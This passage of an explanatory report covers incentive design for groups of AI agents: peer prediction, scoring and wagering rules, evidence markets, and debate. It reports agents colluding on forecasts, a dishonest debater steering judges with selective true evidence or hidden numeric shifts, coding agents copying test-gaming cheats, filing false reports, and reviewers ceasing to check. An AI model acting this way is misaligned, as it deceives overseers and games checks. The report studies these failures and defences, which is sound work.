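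Paying agents just for matching their peers' reports fails when bugs are rare. If only 10% of changes are buggy, an agent that finds a bug should expect its peer to report "no bug" 62% of the time, so a payment for matching would lead it to hide the bug. Miller and colleagues' method instead turns each report into a forecast of the chance that the peer will report a bug. A report of "bug" becomes a forecast of 38%, and a report of "no bug" becomes a forecast of 22%. The agent believes the chance is 38%, so it still does best to report the bug. But to use this method, the designer must know how common bugs are and how accurate the inspections are.

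### Making empty agreement worthless

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose many agents inspect the same change, and an agent that finds a bug expects 68% of the others to find one. Those who do will predict 68%, and the rest will predict 32%, so the agent expects the average prediction to be about 56%. It therefore expects "bug" to be more common than predicted, and it should say "bug". The same reasoning works for an agent that believes it is in the minority. If every agent always says "bug", they will all correctly predict 100%, so no answer will be more common than predicted.

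Other repairs use many tasks at once. A simple version pays two agents for how often they agree on the same change, minus how often their answers on different changes agree. Honest agents agree 68% of the time on the same change and 50% of the time on different changes, so they earn 0.18. Agents that always say "bug" agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) names Correlated Agreement and Determinant-based Mutual Information as more developed methods that compare answers across tasks.

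Comparing tasks doesn't help if both agents base their reports on the same feature and that feature isn't code quality. Suppose both say "bug" whenever the number of changed lines is odd. They then agree on every shared change and on about half of the mismatched ones, which earns them 0.50, nearly three times what they would earn by reporting honestly. Any other feature that both agents can see could be used in the same way. Copies of one model might not need to plan this, because a shared blind spot will also make their reports agree.

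### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models in January 2026. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer (the target) is, before and after reading a different model's answer (the source). The source's reward is

log P(target | source) − log P(target),

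which is positive if reading the source made the target's answer easier to predict. The models take turns in these roles, so none of them knows when its answer is being scored.

In the refund example, an honest source moves the expert's probability for the target's report from 0.50 to 0.68 or 0.32, and receives an average reward of 0.066. If both agents always say "bug" and the expert knows it, the expert's probability for "bug" is 1 before and after the source reports, so the reward is zero. Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, a version of a known result, is that if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. A second theorem relaxes the shared-prior requirement if the pool of models is large and diverse.

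The protection depends on an expert with accurate information about how the other models behave. An expert that treated the always-"bug" pair as honest would raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.68 every time, and each agent would earn 0.31, more than four times the honest reward. In the theorem, the expert is also rewarded for accurate probabilities, which gives it an incentive to detect such behavior, but the experiments used fixed experts. The theorem also assumes that each agent's report depends only on its own private answer, which excludes tricks like counting lines.

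Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Using a judge's ratings to choose the better answer worked less well, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

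The method also separated honest from deceptive models better when the expert was much weaker than the models. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on the source's answer, while an expert able to answer the question alone learns little from it. A misleading answer therefore does more damage to a weak expert's prediction and reduces the source's reward more.

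That advantage disappears with a stronger expert. In a test on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert correlated at 0.19 with whether answers were right. With a seven-billion-parameter expert the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher, while a judge of the same size reached 0.24. Results also varied by subject, with average scores tracking accuracy closely in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and inversely in general knowledge (−0.56). A designer who has a capable judge and can trust it should probably use the judge's scores instead.

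### When half the agents deceive

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover a single deceiver, not collusion. They ran a first test with groups of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, instructing one, two or three copies to deceive. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher than the deceivers when there was one deceiver but lower when there were two or three, in which case training on the scores would have rewarded deception.

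A much smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, resisted deception better. Honest copies still earned more reward than deceptive ones when two of the four copies deceived, and the results were mixed when three did. In every mix, a copy that switched from honesty to deception on its own would have lost reward overall. But these deceivers were each following an instruction to deceive and had not agreed on a lie. Colluding agents could choose the false answer that was easiest for the expert to predict.

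### Paying for an improvement on the last forecast

When the truth will come out, the designer can score forecasts directly. A prediction market does this with many forecasters, and the economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule does it without needing buyers and sellers to find each other. Agents forecast one after another, and each earns the difference between its own score and the previous forecast's. In the logarithmic version, which Hossain and colleagues use, an agent receives

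β log q − β log r,

where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened, r is the probability in the forecast before it, and β sets the size of the payments.

Suppose β is 100 and the market starts with a 50% chance of a bug. A raises the forecast to 60%, and B raises it to 80%.

| | Payment if there is a bug | Payment if there is no bug |
|---|---|---|
| A moves the forecast from 50% to 60% | 18 | −22 |
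| B moves it from 60% to 80% | 29 | −69 |
| Both together | 47 | −92 |

If B believes 80%, it expects to gain about 9 points by reporting that. It would expect only about 5 by exaggerating to 90%, and nothing by repeating A's 60%. Paying nothing for repetition is useful when the agents are copies of one model, because a designer who scored each copy separately would pay for the same information repeatedly. Each agent is scored against the previous agent's forecast, so the intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up, and the designer's total loss depends only on the first and last forecasts. Here that loss cannot exceed 100 × log 2, or about 69 points, however many agents take part.

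Language models seem able to bet more when they are more likely to be right. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six others would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition they only predicted, and in the other they also bet a fictional currency at even odds. Accuracy was 79.1% without betting and 81.5% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With betting, accuracy rose with the stake, from 74% for bets of up to 1,000 coins to 89% for bets between 10,000 and 40,000, and 168 of the 170 largest bets were right. The comparison group gave only yes-or-no predictions, so asking for a confidence rating might have given the same information.

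### Wagers that measure an advantage

In a wagering mechanism, each agent submits a forecast and a stake, and receives a payout based on how its forecast compares with the others'. The designer can then use the stakes as weights when combining the forecasts. In the standard version, an agent that expects to beat the group should stake as much as the rules allow, and one that expects to lose should stake nothing, so the designer can learn little from the stakes about how large an agent's advantage is.

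Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, published a family of mechanisms in July 2026 that they call WALLA. An agent that stakes w receives

w × (s − b − cw),

where s is the score of its forecast, b is a benchmark that depends only on the other agents' forecasts and stakes, and c is a constant that makes large stakes increasingly expensive. The agent cannot influence b, so it does best to forecast honestly. Its best stake is its expected advantage, s − b, divided by 2c.

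In the earlier example, a failed test raises the probability of a bug from 20% to 60%. A has seen the test, while B and C have not and still say 20%. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, and c is 1/2, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments. A expects its own forecast to score 0.76 on average and the others' to score 0.60. It should stake 0.16, for an expected payment of about 0.013. If it staked twice as much, it would expect to gain nothing. If B and C each stake 0.02, the weighted forecast is 52%, compared with 33% for a plain average.

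Weighting by confidence would have given B and C, which are each 80% sure of their answer, more weight than A, which is only 60% sure but has the evidence. Luo and colleagues built a set of forecasting questions to test this situation, in which private evidence often makes the informed model less certain. Weighting by confidence produced worse forecasts than a plain average, while WALLA gave the informed model the largest weight every time.

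In the experiments, each language model stayed fixed while a small added network learned from past payments how much to stake based on the model's internal state. The table compares the accuracy of the combined forecasts. The last column shows the accuracy of a central network that had access to the internal states of all the models.

| Test | Plain average | Weighted by confidence | WALLA | Central network |
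|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies, one of which has the relevant medical abstract | 71.7% | 79.2% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Four different models, medical exam questions | 76.5% | 74.4% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Four different models, general exam questions | 85.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| Four different models, one with a relevant abstract and one with an irrelevant one | 74.6% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% |

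WALLA performed nearly as well as the central network without needing access to the models' internals, which would matter if competing companies owned them. It helped most when one agent had information that the others lacked. On the general exam questions, the best single model scored 87.2%, and combining the four models did not improve on that. None of the models tried to game the payments, since their forecasts came straight from the probabilities they gave each answer. These results therefore don't test the claim that honest forecasting earns the most, which rests on the proof.

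WALLA has two versions because the obvious benchmark can be exploited. If b is the average of the other agents' scores, an agent that knows the others disagree can profit without knowing anything about the code. Suppose B says 0.4 and C says 0.8, with equal stakes. An agent that says 0.6 beats their average score by 0.04 whether or not there is a bug. The other version scores the average of their forecasts, which is also 0.6, so the agent makes no profit. But under that version, an agent can sometimes gain when another agent's forecast improves. Both versions may cost the designer money, though the loss on any question is capped, at 0.5 in the example.

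### Paying for the evidence as well

Bets reveal what agents believe but not why, and sometimes they don't reveal even the beliefs. In the earlier example, a program fails if exactly one of two settings is on, and each agent sees only one of the settings. Both agents forecast a 50% chance of failure, so neither has a reason to bet.

Hossain and colleagues' evidence market, proposed in June 2026, pays agents to submit evidence along with their forecasts, or instead of them. It uses the logarithmic market scoring rule, but β falls as good evidence accumulates. Suppose the market's forecast is 60% that there is a bug, and an agent submits an order that produces a wrong refund, without changing the forecast. If this lowers β from 100 to 90, the agent receives −10 × log 0.6, about 5 points, if there is a bug, and −10 × log 0.4, about 9 points, if there is not. It gains either way, so even an agent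 that refuses to risk a loss has a reason to share what it knows. The expected payment is about 6.7 points at a forecast of 60% but only 2 at 95%, because evidence earns more the closer the forecast is to 50%. The designer's maximum loss stays at 69 points.

Hossain and colleagues considered using peer prediction to judge the quality of evidence but rejected it, because the agents doing the checking may also be trading. An agent that has bet on "bug" has an incentive to approve only evidence of bugs, and one that plans to trade later has an incentive to approve nothing, since each accepted item shrinks the payments still available. The researchers use a language model as the judge instead. If the outcome will become public, the judge states its probabilities before and after reading the new item, and the size of the change is the item's quality.

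This again requires a judge, which peer prediction was supposed to replace. A forged test log earns the same reward as a real one if it changes the judge's view by the same amount. Hossain and colleagues expect a knowledgeable judge to ignore false or repeated evidence, but admit that the judge remains a central point of failure.

The measure also undervalues pieces of evidence that are informative only in combination. The first agent to disclose its setting leaves the judge at 50% and earns nothing. The other can then disclose its own and collect the whole reward, so each would rather wait. Hossain and colleagues prove that full disclosure is an agent's best choice when its turn comes, but they take the order of arrival as given.

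Evidence markets have also been proposed for questions that no future event will settle, such as which of two language models is better at some task. Agents submit test questions, and once there are enough, the market picks a winner by a lottery that favours the model with more right answers. Traders can stake money to challenge the judge's decision to accept or reject a submission, and they lose the stake if the judge stands by the decision.

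The lottery makes it less profitable to withhold unfavourable test questions, but only if it is very random. Suppose the designer wants to stop a trader who holds a tenth of the evidence from shifting either model's chance of winning by more than five percentage points. If one model answers 70% of the questions correctly and the other 50%, then under Hossain and colleagues' bound the better model wins the lottery only 55% of the time. The lottery is meant to settle the bets, and Hossain and colleagues suggest counting correct answers to find out which model is better.

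### Why disagreement invites collusion

Under a proper scoring rule, an agent acting alone gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. But two agents that disagree can lower their combined penalty by coordinating their reports. Suppose A believes there is a 40% chance of a bug, B believes there is an 80% chance, and the designer penalizes each by its Brier score. Their combined penalty is lower if they agree to both report 60%.

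| Reports | Total penalty if there is a bug | Total penalty if there is no bug |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Together they save 0.08 whatever happens. The agreement shifts some of the penalty from one to the other, but they can divide the saving in advance so that both are better off. Copies of one model trained on their combined reward would not need to divide it.

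*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has this weakness whenever the agents disagree. With the Brier score, the gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so agents at 20% and 80% gain nine times as much as agents at 40% and 60%. The designer therefore loses the honest reports when they would be most informative. The agents need not know about the scheme, because an intermediary, such as a program that passes on their forecasts, could submit the average, pay each agent what its honest forecast would have earned, and keep the difference.

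Neither agent has revised its belief, although a designer who saw two reports of 60% would think they agreed. If the designer only wanted a simple average, the collusion would cost money but would not hide the average. But the designer may also want to trust B more than A, track which of them is usually right, or ask a third agent when the two disagree, and identical reports prevent all of these. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, add that the designer cannot count on recovering even the average. In their example, three experts believe 40%, 50% and 90%, and any shared report between 54.6% and 63.7% guarantees them a profit.

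Making the agents compete does not solve the problem. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each receive their own score minus the average of all three scores. The payments always sum to zero, so the three cannot gain as a group. But if A and B both report 60%, they gain about 0.027 between them whatever happens, and C loses the same amount. Chun and Shachter prove that under such rules, any group of two or more agents that excludes at least one other agent can profit from its members' disagreements.

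### Collusion-proof payments and what they cost

Chun and Shachter asked whether any payment rule could reward honesty and also rule out guaranteed profits from collusion, and thought it unlikely. Such a rule does exist for two agents. Each receives its own score minus the other's, so their payments always sum to zero and they cannot profit by colluding. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this does not extend to three or more agents, because the rule must prevent collusion by groups of every size.

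Neyman and Roughgarden found a rule that does. Leaving out a correction term, and writing L for the Brier penalty and m for the number of agents, each agent receives

(m − 1)² × L(average of the other forecasts) − L(own forecast).

An agent acting alone still does best by being honest, because it controls only the last term. But it now benefits when the others are wrong, which cancels the gain from colluding. Suppose there are three agents, so the factor (m − 1)² is 4, and C reports 50%.

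| Reports of A and B | Outcome | Received for others' errors | Charged for own errors | Total for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | Bug | 1.70 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | Bug | 1.62 | 0.32 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | No bug | 2.50 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | No bug | 2.42 | 0.72 | 1.70 |

The total paid to A and B depends only on the average of their reports, so they gain nothing by both moving to 60%. If they changed the average, for example by both reporting 70%, their total would fall to 1.10 with a bug and rise to 1.90 without one, and the profit would no longer be certain. The correction term removes a loophole that exists when every agent outside a colluding pair gives some outcome a probability of zero. An earlier proposal by Freeman and colleagues required forecasts to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, and its payments could grow exponentially as that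 distance shrank.

Neyman and Roughgarden's rule is hard to use in a large group. With ten agents, the factor is 81. If the other nine put the chance of a bug at 70% on average, an agent receives about 7 points for their errors if there is a bug and 40 if there is not. Its own forecast can change its payment by at most one point, and an AI agent in training would have trouble learning from such a small part of its reward.

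The rule also prevents only guaranteed profits, so agents willing to gamble can still expect to gain from a joint lie. Suppose A and B both believe 70%, C still says 50%, and the designer uses the formula above. If A and B report honestly, each expects to earn 0.67. If both report 0%, each expects to earn 0.95, because each gains more from the other's mistake than it loses by its own. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) offers two mechanisms that remove this kind of profit, even if the agents can see each other's predictions.

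There is a more basic problem if the agents talk before they forecast. In a group of ten, an agent earns up to 81 times as much from an error in the others' average as it loses from an equal error of its own, so it has a strong reason to mislead them and none to share evidence. The two-agent version has a milder form of the same flaw. As in debate, the rewards that stop agents from colluding also give them a motive to manipulate, but in debate a rival can warn the judge, and this scheme has no judge.

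A designer using ordinary Brier scores could instead collect every forecast before the agents communicate, so that A and B cannot see and average each other's forecasts. This would not stop two agents from submitting a joint lie they had agreed on earlier, but they would gain nothing from it under the Brier score. After the first forecasts were collected, the agents could talk and forecast again, and the designer would see how far each had moved. But rewarding the second forecast would give them the same reason to collude as before.

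## How one dishonest member moves a group

An agent may mislead its peers even if no payment rule rewards it. Someone may have tampered with its instructions, or it may belong to a company with its own interests. In groups whose members read each other's answers and then answer again, no judge screens such an agent's answers before the others read them. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage one dishonest member can do.

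### A member committed to a wrong answer

Nilayam and colleagues used Du and colleagues' protocol with three agents and four rounds of revision. They instructed the dishonest member to defend a plausible wrong answer within the same length limit as the others. Each experiment compared three copies of one model with groups in which a different model, honest or dishonest, replaced one copy. The table gives the accuracy of the original model's copies only.

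| Original model and problems | Before discussion | After, three copies | After, honest outsider | After, dishonest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, 262 hard mathematics problems | about 44% | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, the same problems | about 76% | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| A one-billion-parameter Llama, 1,319 grade-school problems | about 42% | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

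For the larger Llama, replacing an honest outsider with a dishonest one lowered the group's score by 49 percentage points. About 29 of those points came from losing the honest outsider's help, since three copies of the model without an outsider scored 41.8%. The other 20 points are the drop below that baseline. Persuasion by the dishonest member probably caused most of this drop, although that member also took the place of a third honest copy. For GPT-4.1, nearly all of the seven-point loss came from losing the honest outsider's help. For the small Llama, persuasion accounted for about seven of the 10.5 points lost.

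Nilayam and colleagues measure the harm differently. Of the answers that changed in the first revision, they report the share that were wrong after the change. This measure makes persuasion look negligible because it leaves out how often answers changed. For the larger Llama, the share was 89% among three copies, 35% with an honest outsider and 90% with a dishonest one. But the dishonest outsider also led the copies to change 44% of their answers instead of 12%, so changes to a wrong answer rose from 11% of all answers to 40%.

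The choice of measure matters to a designer who cannot tell whether an outsider is honest. If an honest outsider raises the score by g points and a dishonest one lowers it by h, adding an outsider raises the score on average as long as its chance of being dishonest is below g/(g + h). This limit is 98% for the larger Llama and 77% for the small one by Nilayam and colleagues' measure, but 59% and 34% by final accuracy.

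### Whether mixing models protects the group

Nilayam and colleagues also studied groups in which one of the three copies was dishonest from the start, and tested whether replacing an honest copy with an honest outsider helped. For the questions that every honest member got right before the discussion, they counted how often at least one honest member finished with a wrong answer.

| Original model and problems | Three honest copies | One copy dishonest | One copy dishonest, one honest outsider |
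|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The outsider helped every time, but diversity may not be the reason. The outsider, gpt-oss-120b, was good enough at mathematics to raise the Llama copies from 44% to 71%, and the last column includes its own answers. A strong model may be harder to mislead. Testing an outsider no better than the original model would separate the two explanations.

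The dishonest copy seems to have had almost no net effect on GPT-4.1's accuracy in mathematics. Compared with the honest group, 78 final answers went from right to wrong and 78 went from wrong to right. In some debates the dishonest copy kept the others from correcting a mistake, and in others it kept them from talking themselves out of a right answer.

The quality of the dishonest argument made no clear difference. A bare wrong answer misled GPT-4.1 on 7.5% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and an elaborate false derivation misled it on 10%. Two versions of intermediate detail had lower rates. However, GPT-4.1 lost almost as many right answers when every member was honest, so the dishonest member's effect was too small to compare the arguments well. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gives better evidence that agents copy conclusions. In 77 of the 82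 cases where a message led an agent from a right answer to a wrong one, the agent adopted the same wrong answer the sender gave.

### Openness works in both directions

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analyse such groups with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which agents stay partly attached to their first opinions. Suppose B and C each start with an 80% probability that the refund code has a bug, while A always says 0%. B and C give a weight g to their first opinion and divide the rest equally between the other two agents. They settle at the probability x for which

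x = 0.8g + (1 − g)(x + 0)/2, so x = 1.6g/(1 + g).

If g is 0, A wins completely, no matter how many honest members there are. If g is 0.1, B and C settle at 15%, and if it is 0.5, they settle at 53%. More honest members help when g is above 0. With ten of them and a g of 0.1, the group settles at 42%.

Now suppose A is right. It has seen the program refund the wrong amount and always says 100%, while B and C start at 20%. With a g of 0.1 they reach 85%, but with 0.5 they reach only 47%. The stubbornness that protected them from a liar also limits how much they learn from A, because the rule doesn't depend on whether A has good reasons. Abedini and colleagues report that the model closely matches how groups of language models behave, but Pokharel and Dantu found it a poor fit for their diagnostic discussions.

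Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, tried to set openness by instruction. They gave each agent a written belief with a strength from 1 to 5, and a level of open-mindedness from 1 to 5. In their model of revision,

new strength = old strength + λ × force of the argument,

where λ is the agent's open-mindedness. A higher λ amplifies good and bad arguments alike. The researchers tested this on 46 ethical cases with a known winning and losing argument. Agents with more open-minded instructions changed their beliefs more often, both when they moved to the winning side and when they moved to the losing one.

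The instruction's effect varied by model. On a personality questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, raising the instruction from its lowest level to its highest increased measured open-mindedness from 30 to 71 for Llama-3.3, from 3 to 56 for Phi-4 and from 8 to 53 for GPT-4o-mini. Bilgin and colleagues then set every agent to the highest level and had one agent defend the right answer, or the winning side of an ethical case, against one or more opponents. The table shows how often the defending agent gave up its belief.

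| Model | Exam questions, one opponent | Exam questions, three opponents | Ethical cases, one opponent | Ethical cases, four opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 18.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

A single opponent could cause most of the harm that a group could. Three opponents were less effective than one on the exam questions, and in the ethical cases only Phi-4 yielded clearly more often to a larger group. GPT-4o-mini hardly changed its position even at the highest openness setting, so a designer who tells an agent to "be open-minded" cannot know how open it will be.

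Training can do better than instructions. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tested models, including Llama-3.1-70B, on trivia dialogues. Half the dialogues pushed the model away from a right answer, and half offered it one.

| Training | Right after pressure to abandon a right answer | Right after an offer of the right answer |
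|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| To accept persuasion | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| To resist persuasion | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both, in equal measure | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only to resist made the model nearly impossible to correct and didn't make it better at keeping right answers. In a related test, some training runs left it refusing to answer. Balanced training made models better at both accepting corrections and keeping right answers, whereas each of the six methods described earlier improved one and worsened the other. It taught models to compare how probable they found the two answers. In a smaller Llama with the same training, those two probabilities alone predicted about 96% of its decisions to change or keep its answer.

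This works when an agent can recognise the right answer once it sees it, as it often can with trivia. But if A reports a test log that B cannot inspect, B's sense of what is plausible helps little, and B must again decide how far to trust A.

### Steering a judge with true statements

Checking every statement does not solve the problem either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an imagined debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and debater A can prove it. But A also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance, and can choose which evidence to use.

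Suppose the bridge has 12 serious defects, four due to neglect and eight due to bad design, and any three are enough to prove the case. A presents three that are due to neglect. The judge starts out thinking that neglect is equally likely to have caused four or eight of the defects, and treats A's three as a random sample. There are 56 ways to choose three defects from eight and only four ways to choose three from four, so the judge now puts the odds on eight at 14 to 1, a probability of about 93%. A's statements are all true and the verdict is right, but the judge now wrongly believes that neglect caused most of the defects. A could have presented the same kind of evidence whichever cause was more common, which makes this manipulation in the sense used earlier. A judge who knew that A had picked the defects for this purpose would have stayed at even odds.

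Opposed rewards don't prevent this, because B gains nothing by mentioning the other defects if they also show that the bridge is unsafe. Holland and colleagues describe the gap by giving the agent two objectives:

U = Φ + λΨ,

where Φ is its success at the task, such as winning the debate, Ψ is whatever else it wants from the exchange, and λ is how much it cares about Ψ. The danger lies in strategies that increase Ψ while keeping the expected value of Φ above the level the designer accepts. A designer who looks only at verdicts will see nothing wrong.

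Holland and colleagues prove that in one type of debate, a debater can reveal a hidden fact to the judge with little effect on its chance of winning, though they do not test this on language models. In their version of doubly-efficient debate, debater A reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and debater B can challenge a report that is too far off. B must tolerate small differences because honest estimates also contain random error. A can therefore shift every report by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on a hidden fact that the debate is not about. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is at least 150 and larger for computations that are more sensitive to errors, A wins about as often as it would without the shift. The information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the judge could work the fact out. Larger shifts reveal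 the fact sooner but make A more likely to lose the debate.

With d at 150, the largest safe shift is 1/2,400, so the hidden fact would take roughly 2,400², or six million, steps to leak. In the bridge example, three statements were enough, because a choice between whole pieces of evidence conveys far more than a tiny change in a number. The theorem also concerns the leaking of a true fact, but Holland and colleagues note that Ψ could instead measure how close the judge comes to a belief that the agent is trying to instill.

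A partial remedy is to let B challenge the average error over the last W reports. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average while a steady slant remains, so the smallest slant that B can prove shrinks in proportion to 1/√W. An agent with a slant of at least 1/(d√W) then wins at most one debate in 150. To catch the shifts that the original rules let through, W must be more than 256, and the judge has to check all W steps. The remedy does not address an agent's biased choice of which true facts to report.

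### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also influence one another without arguing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments, mostly with GPT-5.6 Luna, on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong result, so a correct program would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy that test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, where software added the label "accepted" to anything that passed the visible tests.

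Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The cheater did not need to persuade the others, since adding a message in which it recommended its approach made no difference in another experiment.

A cheat in the record shows other agents how to cheat and suggests that cheating is allowed. Apparent permission had a large effect on its own. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen a cheat, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record and weren't told this. Seeing the method also mattered. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

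Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The planted cheater may not have caused all of this cheating, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing only six honest teammates fail. Cheating also depended on the problem, and on a second one none of 3,055 submissions broke the rule.

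Models also differ in how they respond to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But according to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The paper also found that small models that had learned to cheat in training could pass the habit to stronger ones, and that a group may start sending more of its tasks to the cheaters.

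Agents may be less likely to copy a cheat they hear about than one they see in working code. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) told three recent models that a peer had altered a test it was forbidden to change, and in some cases that the peer had not been penalized. None of the models followed its example, though each condition had at most seven runs. A forged message granting permission led GPT-5.6 Sol to alter the test in two of seven runs when it had unrestricted tools.

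### Agents that report cheating

Some agents try to stop cheating. In Zhang's teams of three, which shared a message board, agents usually checked a peer's claim before acting on it. Teams of three different models recognised the impossible test in 19 of 21 runs, and teams of three identical models did so in 14. The Claude model in the mixed teams often told the others what not to do and alerted a human. In a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, Paglieri and colleagues (2026) watched cheating spread through a swarm of research agents. Vaid recounts that some agents reported the cheating to the rest but had no tools to stop it.

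Vaid's experiments suggest that such warnings have to come early. A warning in the team chat left 20% of agents cheating when the record showed a cheat without a label, but 82% when the record already marked the cheat as accepted. A second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the 256-agent networks, 12% of agents cheated when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% when they didn't. Reversing an acceptance after an audit also helped, but only lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better than labelling them.

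A designer can give reports more force by removing reported agents, but dishonest agents can file reports too. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated competing marketers, competing chatbots and fishing fleets sharing a lake. Half of the agents were models trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Many of these agents broke the rules, and those acting as marketers and chatbots also filed false reports against competitors. When any report led to removal, honest agents in those two simulations were removed nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishing simulation, the badly trained agents mostly reported real offenders, perhaps because overfishing hurt them as well.

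Ye and Steinhardt then tested four repairs. In the simplest, a small model checks each report before anyone is removed. A harsher version also removes agents whose reports fail the check. The other two give each agent a reputation,

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that passed the check and f the number that failed. A report from an agent with a low reputation carries less weight, and may not trigger a check at all. An agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones: after three of each, its reputation is still 5/9, down from 2/3 at the start. In the escalating version, each false report counts for more than the last. If they count as 3, 6 and 9, the same agent falls to 5/24.

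The table shows how well each rule singled out the rule-breakers. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every agent reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove authors of rejected reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reputation with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

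Removing agents whose reports were rejected did worse than chance among the chatbots, because honest agents also make mistakes. But it was the best rule when Ye and Steinhardt explicitly told the dishonest agents to abuse the reporting system, since those agents kept getting caught. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of dishonest agent, so they are the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what to expect. Abedini and colleagues apply a similar idea to discussions by lowering agents' trust in a suspected manipulator, and report that this limits the manipulator's influence without preventing cooperation. Ye and Steinhardt's rules depend on the model that checks the reports, and none of their dishonest agents tried to deceive that model.

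## Two agents that learn to approve each other's work

Many AI systems rely on agents to check one another's work. In the earlier example, the reviewer earned a point whenever a code change went through, so it had an obvious reason to approve everything. The checking game in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) rewards reviewers for judging correctly, but most of them still stop checking.

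### A log too long to send

Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember all of them. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, use the game unchanged and describe an episode like this:

1. Each agent does its own task, such as finding out whether a function has a bug or searching a set of data. Software keeps a log of every tool the agent uses.
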